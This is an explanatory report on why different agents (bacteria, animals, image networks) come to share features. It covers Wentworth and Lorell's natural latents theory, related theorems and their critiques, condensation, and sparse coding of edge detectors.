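# Why humans, neural networks and bacteria come to use similar features

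## What it means for different agents to share a feature

Living things and trained machines with very different origins often respond to the same things in their surroundings. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* compares the current concentration of an attractant such as sugar with the concentration moments earlier, and tends to swim straight for longer while it is rising (*Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*). In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel reported neurons in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular orientations (recounted in *The Giant Hippocampus*, 2026). The first layer of a trained image network often ends up with similar edge detectors, whatever task the network learned (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). People also sort what they see into kinds such as animals and food. *Characterizing universal object representations across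 vision models* (2026) compared 162 vision models and found that the groupings of images that recurred most across models mostly followed kinds like these.

No one designed the networks' edge detectors or the bacterium's features. The resemblance might come from the world, from how such systems learn or evolve, from something they copied, or from how researchers measure similarity. We need some terms to tell these explanations apart.

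### Terms

Here, an *agent* is a system shaped by evolution or training that takes in information and acts or predicts in ways that serve some end. Both bacteria and image classifiers fit this definition. A stone that warms up in the sun carries a little information about the weather, but it isn't an agent.

A *feature* is a quantity in the world that some internal state of an agent tracks, such as an edge at a certain angle, a rising concentration, or the presence of a dog. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for the internal state itself. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat features as directions in a layer's activity, or weighted combinations of its artificial neurons. In this report, such a direction is part of the *representation*, the pattern of internal activity with which an agent encodes an input. Two agents can share a feature even if they represent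 it in completely different ways. For example, a robot that climbed sugar gradients could record a rise in concentration as a number in memory, while *E. coli* can track the same rise only through its chemistry.

A feature is *interpretable* if people can recognise and name it by examining what makes the internal state respond. This can take a lot of work. To show that certain neurons in an image network detect curves, Olah and colleagues generated images that excited those neurons, checked which photographs also excited them, and tested them on artificial curves at many angles. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand and got similar behaviour. The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so no single name fits it.

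Even a good name for a feature can be imprecise. "Rising sugar" is a fair label for what *E. coli* tracks, but in *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion*, Jiang, Ouyang and Tu (2010) found with a computational model that the cell's drift follows the slope of the logarithm of the concentration. A rise from 1 unit to 2 therefore affects the drift as much as a rise from 100 to 200 over the same distance.

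An *abstraction* is a summary that keeps only the small part of the information about a system that is useful for many other purposes. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the independent AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a gear. A gear consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. According to *Natural Latents*, the concept "dog" similarly summarises what is informative about many dogs and leaves out the details of any particular one.

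A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity in a model that helps explain the observations. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. An observer who sees only the results can explain them by treating the choice of coin as a latent variable.

A second observer could use a model with no hidden coin, in which the first flip is fair and the second matches it with probability 0.82. Both models give two heads a probability of 0.41, two tails 0.41, and each mixed result 0.09, so they could not be distinguished by any number of two-flip trials. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* starts from a similar situation, in which two agents have learned to make the same predictions from the same data but may have different latent variables. Good prediction therefore doesn't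 guarantee shared concepts, so when agents do share them, there must be some further explanation.

### Information in bits

Information theory puts numbers on words like "tracks" and "a small part of the information". The *entropy* of a variable X measures how uncertain one is about it before looking:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X. A result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its frequent heads carry only 0.15 bits each and its rare tails carry 3.32 bits each.

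*Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average after learning Y. Say a witness watches a fair coin and reports the result correctly nine times in ten. Anyone who hears the report is now in the same position as someone betting on the bent coin, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain out of the original 1. The difference is the *mutual information* between coin and report:

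I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. It also doesn't depend on which word stands for which outcome, so a witness who said "tails" for every head and "heads" for every tail would convey the full bit, as a truthful one would.

In the bag example, the first flip carries 0.32 bits about the second because it is evidence about which coin is being flipped. Once the observer knows the coin, the first flip adds nothing. In symbols, I(X₁;X₂) = 0.32 and I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0, where Λ stands for the coin and the bar means that the observer already knows it. The coin therefore accounts for all the dependence between the flips. It would be a *natural latent* if the observer could also identify it from either flip alone. A single flip is too noisy for that, but if each part were a long run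 of flips, either run alone would almost determine the coin.

Tracking a feature requires mutual information above zero, but this is a weak requirement. The raw pixels of a photograph carry at least as much information about whether it shows a dog as the output of any dog detector that works from those pixels, since processing can't add information about the dog. To have the feature, an agent needs some internal state that separates the feature from the other information in its input.

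### Where the question came from

Wentworth came to the subject partly through biology. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that biologists always describe *E. coli* as collecting information, keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions based on it. But the models they write down are dynamical systems, which specify how quantities in the cell change over time, with the occasional feedback loop. Nothing in those equations obviously corresponds to a goal or a belief. Wentworth compared the larger models to the inside of a neural network, because a computer can run them easily but a person learns very little from looking at the numbers. He wanted a way to start from the low-level dynamics and recover the world model that the biologists seem to see.

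The word "agent" raises the same difficulty. The laws of physics don't specify a boundary between a cell and the water around it, so Wentworth considers an agent's boundary to be an abstraction, and thinks a theory of agents first needs a theory of abstraction.

In October 2024, participants in a discussion beneath *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* asked more generally why interpretable features seem to turn up in agents from humans to neural networks to bacteria. The two sides disagreed about how much an answer would explain. One thought that a simple mathematical model could explain the recurrence without showing which features matter. The other wanted to settle the factual questions first, including when one agent uses a latent variable that another lacks.

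### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's own answer is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims, which can fail separately.

*Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary with few variables contains all the information that is relevant far away. For example, when balls bounce in a closed box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows with each collision until no useful information about the starting arrangement remains. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed. Wentworth also ran a simulation of a randomly connected network of variables. According to a comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, two distant regions of 110 variables each shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information, depending on how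 one counts. This supports abstractability in a toy world, but it can't show whether the summaries match human concepts, because people have no concepts for pieces of a random network.

*Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of agents learn roughly the same summaries. The argument for it again depends on distance. A mouse fleeing a cat can ignore the movement of each hair, since noise swamps those effects before they reach the mouse, but it does need the cat's position and direction. An animal with quite different aims would need them too, according to *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's programme. The review also notes that convergence assumes the summaries agents really use are roughly discrete. An agent could track a gear's speed, its temperature, or any of a continuum of weighted mixtures of the two, so convergence requires that agents use speed and temperature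 but not the mixtures.

Humans are a partial counterexample. Another comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep course by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes doesn't exist. Both groups were human and looked at the same ocean, but their concepts differed enough to cause confusion. Wentworth replies to objections of this kind that a mind's needs and surroundings determine which natural abstractions it picks up. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but would form one if they encountered it. That seems right about snow, but it weakens the claim, because agents that could share the same summaries may or may not do so, depending on their lives and tools.

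*Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. Wentworth's evidence is that babies learn "apple" from one or two examples. There are about a million possible images of just 20 black-or-white pixels. A rule for "apple" must classify each one as an apple or not, so there are about 2 to the power of a million possible rules. Each labelled example supplies at most one bit of information, so a learner with no preferences among the rules would need about a million examples, and real images are far larger. Babies must therefore start with a short list of candidate concepts, and adults must share most of that list, or babies would not learn what adults mean by the word. This is a strong argument that humans share concepts, but it doesn't show whether the list reflects the structure of the world or the structure of human brains.

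Machines could also converge on summaries that people lack. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth shading on the other, apparently as a cue to object boundaries. They had not expected such a feature, but it made sense to them once they understood it.

### Four explanations

Four things could explain why agents that started differently end up with similar features. The first is an *environmental constraint*, a regularity in the world that any good predictor would have to capture. The second is a *learning constraint*, something the agents have in common as learners, such as limited resources, the same objective, a similar architecture, or the search that training or evolution carries out. The third is a *common source* from which the agents inherited the features, such as shared ancestry, shared training data or labels that humans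 wrote. The fourth is a *measurement artefact*, where the features may only appear similar because of the similarity measure or because observers notice only what they can interpret.

In their pure forms, the four make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes one thing and holds the others still.

| Explanation | New environment, same learner | New learner, same environment | New measure, same agents |
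|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental constraint | Features change to fit the new regularities | The same features return | Agreement remains |
| Learning constraint | Similar learners still agree, and old features may persist where they no longer help | Features diverge | Agreement remains |
| Common source | Agreement lasts only if the agents still draw on one source | Agreement lasts as long as the source does | Agreement remains |
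| Measurement artefact | Agents with unrelated inputs still seem to agree | Even untrained systems seem to agree | Agreement drops to chance |

In real cases, the environment and the learner often both shape an agent's features, and Wentworth's own account needs both. He pointed out in the AXRP interview that an agent could scramble its inputs, unscramble them before acting and still behave optimally, even though anyone looking inside it would see only noise. A regular environment is therefore not enough to produce readable features. Wentworth expects learning to supply the rest by selecting for solutions that still work after small changes to the agent or its data.

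*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point against Wentworth. Convergence among similar learners under similar pressures doesn't show that the abstraction they reach belongs to the world. The post also divides "the environment" into layers: physics, the scale at which an agent lives, its sensors, and, for some systems, human-made data. The middle layers matter because what is worth tracking depends on how the agent moves. In the same chemical gradient, a bacterium that swims fast meets large changes over time, while one that crawls along a surface meets larger differences between the two ends of its body, as *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* explains.

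When agents share a feature because it came from a common source, it is easiest to mistake the feature for one the environment imposes if that source is human. A network that has to predict the English captions under photographs will learn English categories, whether or not they are useful for describing nature. A fair test would keep the environment the same and remove the human contribution, for example by training on images that nobody captioned or chose. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the features their models share reflect the visual world itself, but they also grant that they studied everyday objects and models built for tasks that people find useful, so their comparison doesn't rule out a common human source.

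Measurement is the easiest of the four to overlook. The Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks approach one shared representation of reality as they improve, rests on similarity scores. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes how a team in Maria Brbic's laboratory kept asking what those scores meant. Mahner and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they described each model by lists of non-negative numbers, one number per image, and any two such lists overlap somewhat even if they are unrelated. They shuffled the images in one model's lists, measured how much agreement was left, and corrected their scores for it. They also scored every grouping for recurrence before asking people to name a sample of the groupings, so the raters' sense of what was readable didn't affect those scores.

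## Mathematical conditions under which two agents must share a concept

The two observers of the bent coins made identical predictions, although only one of them believed in a hidden coin. In *Natural Latents* (September 2025), Wentworth and David Lorell worked out when agents who make the same predictions cannot differ in this way. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, hold beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence by Bayes' rule. Each has a model of two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, such as the contents of two boxes, or of one box at two times. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. But Alice's model also has a latent variable Λ_A and Bob's has a latent variable Λ_B, and these latent variables may have nothing obvious in common.

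Alice wants to be sure that Bob has her concept, however he thinks. For Wentworth and Lorell, this means that Alice's latent Λ_A is a function of Bob's latent Λ_B, so knowing the value of Λ_B is enough to work out the value of Λ_A. Equivalently, the conditional entropy H(Λ_A|Λ_B) is 0.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent for anyone who knows its value:

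I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate between the observations, because people usually want the latent variables in their models to explain why the observations are correlated.

A latent is *redundant* if X₁ alone is enough to work out its value, and so is X₂ alone:

H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0

For example, if X₁ and X₂ are small patches from a picture of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant to the extent that one can work it out from either patch.

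A natural latent must be both a mediator and redundant. Either condition is easy to meet alone. X₁ is itself a mediator, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn any more about it from X₂. A constant is redundant, because its value is known without looking at anything. To meet both conditions, a variable must contain enough information to be a mediator but not too much to be redundant.

A few flips are nearly enough to determine which of the two bent coins was chosen. One flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, five leave about 0.04 bits, and ten leave about 0.003.

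### Why Bob's latent must contain Alice's

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant. Then there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Now fix the value of Λ. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, any function of X₁ alone is independent of any function of X₂ alone. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Two quantities can be both equal and independent only if neither of them varies, because otherwise anyone who saw one would know the other. So fixing Λ also fixes Λ′. In symbols:

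H(Λ′|Λ) = I(f₁(X₁);f₂(X₂)|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0

The first equality holds because the information a variable carries about an exact copy of itself equals its entropy. The inequality holds because processing can't add information.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so Bob's latent determines hers. Bob's may also contain other information. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in labelling, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. A natural latent is therefore the smallest possible mediator and the largest possible redundant variable.

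Only a redundant latent gives Alice this guarantee. She doesn't know which mediator Bob uses, and it could be X₁ or X₂, so her latent must be a function of each, which is the definition of redundancy. The observer who didn't believe in a hidden coin predicted the second flip directly from the first, so his latent was the first flip, and nobody can recover the coin from a single flip. With runs of ten flips, Alice could almost always recover the coin from his latent, even if he never thought about coins.

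It would be unusual for Bob to use raw observations as his latent, so a guarantee that covers this case may be stricter than Alice needs. If she knew that Bob kept only short summaries, for example, other latents might also translate.

This is the purely environmental explanation of convergence, because whether a variable is a natural latent depends only on how it relates to X₁ and X₂, not on the learner. But the theorem also assumes that Bob predicts correctly and that his latents mediate. Both assumptions are about Bob as a learner, and a proof can't establish that they hold for a brain or a neural network.

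### A gas and two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Before measuring it, Alice is unsure of its temperature. Any chunk of gas that is small compared with the container but large compared with a molecule gives her a very precise estimate, so temperature is approximately redundant across chunks. The molecules move chaotically, so if two chunks aren't too close together, the details of one carry almost no information about the other beyond the temperature. Temperature therefore also approximately mediates between chunks. If Bob describes the same chunks with some strange quantity of his own that mediates between them, Alice can recover the temperature from it.

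The gas example is informal, but the paper also includes a numerical one. Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same one.

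On average, the second batch leaves little uncertainty about whether the first had mostly heads or mostly tails. If the second batch has 600 heads, the chance that the first had mostly tails is below one in 100,000. If it has 505, that chance is about 40%, which leaves almost a full bit of uncertainty. Results this close are rare. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the uncertainty comes mostly from biases between 0.47 and 0.53, which are 6% of the possibilities. The average uncertainty should therefore be around 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

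The approximate version of the theorem adds up the errors. If ε_med is the amount by which mediation fails and ε_red the amount by which redundancy fails, then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

So someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful calculation lowers this limit to 0.058 bits.

Neither the median nor the exact bias is a good natural latent in this example. The median leaves out most of what the two batches have in common, and neither batch alone is enough to determine the exact bias.

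### How close to natural a latent can be

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are linked by a rule that never fails and are otherwise independent. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (June 2026), 1% noise is enough to break such a rule. The paper connects natural latents to two older measures of common information. Gács and Körner (1973) measured the largest variable that two people can each compute with certainty from their own observation. Wyner (1975) measured the least information that a mediator, a variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once it is known, can carry. Mutual information always lies between these two measures, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

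| X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is... | Largest redundant variable | Mutual information | Smallest mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| an exact copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| a copy, but a fresh flip replaces it one time in 100 | 0 bits | 0.955 bits | 0.995 bits |
| a witness's report, correct nine times in ten | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.87 bits |

Any noise makes every combination of values possible, so the largest redundant variable drops to zero. Two people who must be certain to write down the same thing can then only write down something they agreed on in advance.

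Real natural latents are therefore approximate, and *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a July 2026 sequel, works out how good the approximation can be. In its main example, Alice and Bob watch one room through cameras in opposite corners. The redundancy error on Alice's side is I(Λ;X₂|X₁), the amount that Bob's feed would add to her knowledge of the latent. For any latent and any two views,

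I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors. The right side is the information that the latent carries beyond what the views share, plus any dependence between the views that it does not explain. For the coin and the witness, the smallest exact mediator carries 0.87 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits, so the redundancy errors add up to 0.34 bits.

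More data doesn't always help. Suppose Alice and Bob each watch a long run of rolls of the same biased die. The exact bias mediates between the runs. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data, which halves the variance of her estimate and gives her half a bit more information about the bias, whether each run contains a thousand rolls or a million.

Agents can do better by leaving a little of the dependence unexplained. For two almost identical measurements with Gaussian noise, the best compromise has an error of about 0.2 bits on each condition. That error is minor at a correlation of 0.999, where the measurements share about 4.5 bits. At a correlation of 0.5, they share only 0.21 bits, and a latent that explained all of it would have a redundancy error of 0.29 bits for each measurement. So agents whose measurements overlap strongly can share rich concepts with small errors, while agents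 whose measurements overlap weakly may have no shared concept worth using.

### From noisy latents to definite ones

The examples of the cameras and the die use a looser kind of redundancy than the original theorem. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (August 2025) illustrates this with the temperature of a room, which affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, and vice versa, but you still don't know the temperature. The temperature is a *stochastic* natural latent, for which I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) are small. A *deterministic* natural latent must meet the stricter condition that H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are small.

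This case is easy to repair if the mirror and your skin change at about the same temperature. One can replace the temperature with a two-valued variable that records which side of that point it is on, and either observation then nearly determines the variable. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof that something similar always works. A reply to *$500 Bounty Problem* illustrates the hope with a latent written as a string of binary digits. The later digits are mostly random, so one can discard them and keep the first.

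Four months later they announced a proof of their own. They began by *resampling* the latent, or drawing a new value for it using only what one of the observations implies about it. This made one redundancy condition hold exactly. They then improved the latent until none of its errors could shrink without another growing, and merged any values that gave the same predictions. But the proof relied on an incorrect earlier result that resampling preserves redundancy. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw, and Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it.

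In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell published a new proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It covers any two observables with finitely many values. For any latent, however noisy, some function of the observables has deterministic errors that add up to no more than C times the latent's stochastic errors, where C is the same in every case. Lorell's proof had C = 1771, and other people, also using AI models, soon lowered it to 698 and then to 96. C can't be lower than about 1.95, and Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the lowest C that works is around 2. There is also a computer-checked version for more than two observables, with a limit that depends on how many there are.

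With C = 96, stochastic errors that total 0.001 bits guarantee a deterministic latent with errors of at most 0.096 bits, which is useful. For the exact bias of the die, the errors total about 1 bit, so the bound is about 96 bits, which is worthless. Unless C can be lowered, the result is useful only when the stochastic errors are very small. The proof is also so unwieldy that Lorell declined to write it out in prose, and it gives little idea of why the result is true.

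Lorell's theorem limits only the sum of the errors. A stronger version, in which the deterministic latent must explain at least as much of the dependence as the noisy one did, is false. For a counterexample, take a fair coin flip, a noisy copy of it, and a latent that equals the first flip one time in 1,000 and is otherwise blank. This latent explains a thousandth of the dependence with a tiny redundancy error. A deterministic latent either is constant and explains none of the dependence, or has a redundancy error at least 1,000 times as large.

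### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable common to all the observations, but concepts often form hierarchies, such as "animal", "dog" and "my neighbour's dog", in which each concept applies to fewer things than the one before. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) covers systems of latents, each relevant to its own subset of the observations.

*Condensation*, an introduction to the theory, compares it to running an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The system is judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, and less is better. Suppose visitors ask about the history of Paris or Lyon, each answer takes 10 pages, and 4 of those pages, on the kings of France, are the same for both.

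| Notebooks | Paris only | Lyon only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each city | 10 pages | 10 pages | 20 pages |
| One for everything | 16 pages | 16 pages | 16 pages |
| Kings (4 pages), Paris (6), Lyon (6) | 10 pages | 10 pages | 16 pages |

Keeping the kings in their own notebook minimizes how much each visitor has to read. In ordinary compression, where only the total length counts, a single notebook for everything would be just as good.

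In the mathematical version, questions become observed variables, notebooks become latents, and pages become bits of entropy. The *conditioned score* for a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of the relevant latents, each conditioned on the more general latents that a clerk would fetch with it. A notebook on fluid mechanics, for example, can be shorter if the reader also has one on differential equations. The score is never lower than the joint entropy of the answers. If it equals the joint entropy for every set of questions, the condensation is *perfect*.

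Natural latents are a special case. One notebook, tagged with both questions, holds the natural latent Λ, and two others hold the remaining information about X₁ and X₂. Answering the first question then takes H(Λ) + H(X₁|Λ) bits, which equals the minimum, H(X₁), only if X₁ determines Λ. The same holds for X₂, so answering each question in the fewest bits requires redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ. When redundancy holds, answering both questions takes H(X₁,X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ) bits, which is as low as possible only if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that they are independent given Λ.

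Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same variables are both perfect, a latent in one, together with all the more general latents above it, contains exactly the same information as the matching bundle in the other. An approximate version of the result covers imperfect scores. In a perfect condensation, any single observation is enough to work out all the latents that contribute to it, much as a baby can learn "apple" from an example or two. Clusters of points come close to this. If 36 points fall into four clusters, and the clusters fall into two groups, one point is often enough for a fair estimate of its cluster's centre.

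Some data don't condense well. One example is a pair of fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three variables are independent, so they have no common information that could be stored once and shared. Storing the three variables separately takes 3 bits, but together they contain only 2 bits of information, because any two determine the third.

In other data, the two agents' latents don't match one to one. Eisenstat gives the example of a random walk, which one agent might summarise by its position at certain times and another by its position at different times. Each of one agent's variables then depends on a few of the other's. If brains and networks are related in this way, looking for one-to-one matches between their features would miss much of the agreement.

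The theory also leaves out limits on computation. It assumes the clerks can follow any instructions in the notebooks, however long the work takes, but no brain or machine can do that.

### When predictions agree only roughly

The theorems about natural latents allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they require Alice and Bob to agree about the observables. Real agents with different experiences will nearly always disagree about them, and Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that this is a serious gap.

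One example is a communication line that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the line works and the output equals the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. For Alice, the million-bit message is very nearly a natural latent. For Bob, an empty latent is very nearly natural, because under his beliefs it leaves only about a billionth of a bit of dependence between input and output unexplained.

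Alice and Bob's probability distributions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions. That is roughly how much evidence it would take to persuade either of them of the other's view. But their latents differ by a million bits, and the difference could be far larger with a longer line. In a comment on the forum version of *Natural Latents*, a co-author acknowledges that the theory still isn't robust to approximate agreement, though there are partial workarounds.

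The example is less damaging than it looks. Alice and Bob expect completely different things from the line, so few people would say they agree. The construction also needs a gap of more than about 20 bits for a line of this length. If Bob gave the working line a much higher probability, his empty latent would leave too much unexplained. One commenter also pointed out that a sensible agent in this position would keep both theories, with separate latents for each. Alice and Bob would then have the same two sets of concepts and disagree only about which set applies.

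Another commenter doubted that concepts *should* survive every small update, since one short paper with a decisive experiment can change how researchers think about the whole brain. Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. If the agents construct their latents by resampling, they roughly agree on what each value of the latent implies about the message, though they disagree about which values are likely. The general limit on this disagreement grows with the number of variables, and Wentworth and Lorell call it mediocre.

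### Sensors, goals and memory

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) objects more broadly that agents converge because they resemble each other, and that the world contributes very little. Suppose two otherwise identical systems explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. Only the first is likely to form a concept of blue. The theorem doesn't apply to blue, because the systems have no common observations of colour. It does apply to patterns of brightness, so they must still share any natural latents over those. Wentworth replied that different sensors matter less as agents become more capable. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they now have useful concepts of both.

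In a thought experiment from the same post, two systems with identical sensors play a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels that starts in a random state. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a black square in the middle with a white rim. If their programs have to be short, the first will probably use the concept "top half" and the second "middle square". With unlimited memory, either could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels and have no such concept.

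If the starting pixels are independent, a latent has nothing to explain, so the only natural latent over them is empty. The concepts in this game then come entirely from the systems' goals and limited memory, which are learning constraints. According to one reply, if both systems played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. Other agents' goals can therefore be part of the environment.

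Wentworth accepts that if agents with fairly general abilities shared an environment but had different goals and constraints, their failure to converge would count against his hypothesis. He expects weaker agents to use only some of the natural abstractions. Testing this requires a measure of ability that doesn't depend on which concepts an agent has. Otherwise, anyone could explain away a failure by calling the agent too weak.

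### From a possible translation to a real feature

Even if the world contains a natural latent, a real learner may not represent it. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of general relativity. It may be the correct way to think about gravity, but many agents will never use it, because they don't care about gravity or because Newton's laws are good enough for them.

The theorem leaves the same gap. It guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but Bob may never compute that function. If his latent lists the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk of gas, anyone with the list can calculate the temperature. But Bob might lack the temperature feature, because he might have no internal state that tracks temperature separately from everything else. The calculation could also be too long for any real agent to carry out.

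*Natural Latents* offers two informal reasons to expect learners to use the concepts their environment makes available. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel should tend to pass the natural latent through it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. Wentworth added, in his replies to *Abstractions are not Natural*, that an agent could do without natural abstractions by simulating the world in full detail, but it would need an enormous amount of computation or data. All of these arguments depend on limits that the learner faces. Without such limits, an agent would be under no pressure to use a concept, even if the environment made it available.

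### Which latents matter

The world may also contain too many natural latents for naturalness alone to pick out the ones that matter. One critic argued that real agents end up with a vast, branching collection of them, nearly all irrelevant to communication or to understanding what an agent is doing. The critic added that most agents can themselves be ignored, like obscure, weak species of microbe.

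Wentworth replied that latents differ in how much of space and time they cover. An agent can learn what all cats have in common from cats all over the Earth, but it can learn one cat's genome only from that cat's cells, so the genome matters to far fewer agents and decisions. Without other information, one should expect latents that cover more of the world to be more relevant, though an agent that often meets one particular cat has a reason to make an exception.

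The critic was not convinced, because a mouse has to avoid every cat, starting with the first, and what cats have in common may not be what matters most about them. In extreme cases, coverage is also a poor guide to what organisms track. The faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe has almost the same temperature in every direction, so its temperature covers more of space than any fact about cats or sugar, but as far as anyone knows no animal tracks it. *E. coli* follows changes in chemical concentration over a few body lengths of water, because that is where it finds food.

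## Theories that place the cause in the learner

The theorems about natural latents don't explain why a real learner would use the concepts they identify. Other theories start from what uses up a learner's resources, how it searches for solutions, and what it must succeed at.

### Sparse coding and edge detectors

*Efficient coding* is the idea that sensory neurons describe the world as cheaply as they can. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed it in 1961, and Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned one version of it into a learning algorithm. Their model describes each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of templates, and looks for the templates and weights that minimise

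E = Σ [B(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

B(x,y) is the brightness of the patch at one pixel. The template φᵢ is a small image that stays the same from patch to patch, and aᵢ is the activity of the unit that represents it. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, summed over the pixels. The second term penalizes activity using a function S, such as the absolute value or log(1 + x²), which makes the penalty smaller for one strongly active unit than for several weakly active units with the same total energy. The constant σ sets the scale of the activities, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and low activity.

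*Sparse models for Computer Vision* (2017) divides training into two alternating steps, coding and learning. In coding, the algorithm uses its current templates to find the activities that best balance accuracy and sparseness for each patch. In learning, it adjusts the templates slightly to improve that balance. After many patches of natural scenes, the templates look like short edges at various positions, angles and scales, much like the preferred stimuli of the neurons that Hubel and Wiesel found. Hubel and Wiesel had explained how a neuron could detect an edge by pooling signals from simpler cells. Sparse coding offers a reason why neurons should detect edges at all. According to *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), the brain has to represent the world with as few spikes as possible.

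A patch of four pixels in a row is enough to show how the two terms work together. One possible code has a unit for each pixel. Another has a unit for the whole line, plus three units for patterns that are light on two pixels and dark on the other two. All templates have length 1, since otherwise a system could cut its activity just by making the templates brighter. If S is the absolute value, the activity costs are:

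| Image | One unit per pixel | Line unit and three patterns |
|---|---|---|
| All four pixels bright | 4 | 2 |
| One pixel bright | 1 | 2 |

Both codes reconstruct every image perfectly, so the first term is the same for both. The second term, the penalty, depends on the images. The line code has a lower average penalty if lines make up more than a third of the images, and the pixel code has a lower one if most images are isolated dots. In natural scenes, the boundaries of objects are nearly straight over short distances, so one short oriented template can replace many pixels. If the pixels were independent Gaussian noise, every set of perpendicular templates would have the same average penalty.

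The form of the penalty also matters. If it were the sum of the squared activities, it would be 4 for the line and 1 for the dot under both codes. A related method, principal components analysis, finds the templates that capture the most variation in the images. Olshausen and Field applied it to 8-by-8 patches of natural scenes in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996). The resulting templates spread across the whole patch and did not resemble the full range of neurons in the visual cortex. The method uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, but an edge is a relation among many pixels at once. Olshausen and Field point out that much of the important structure in natural images also involves relations among many pixels.

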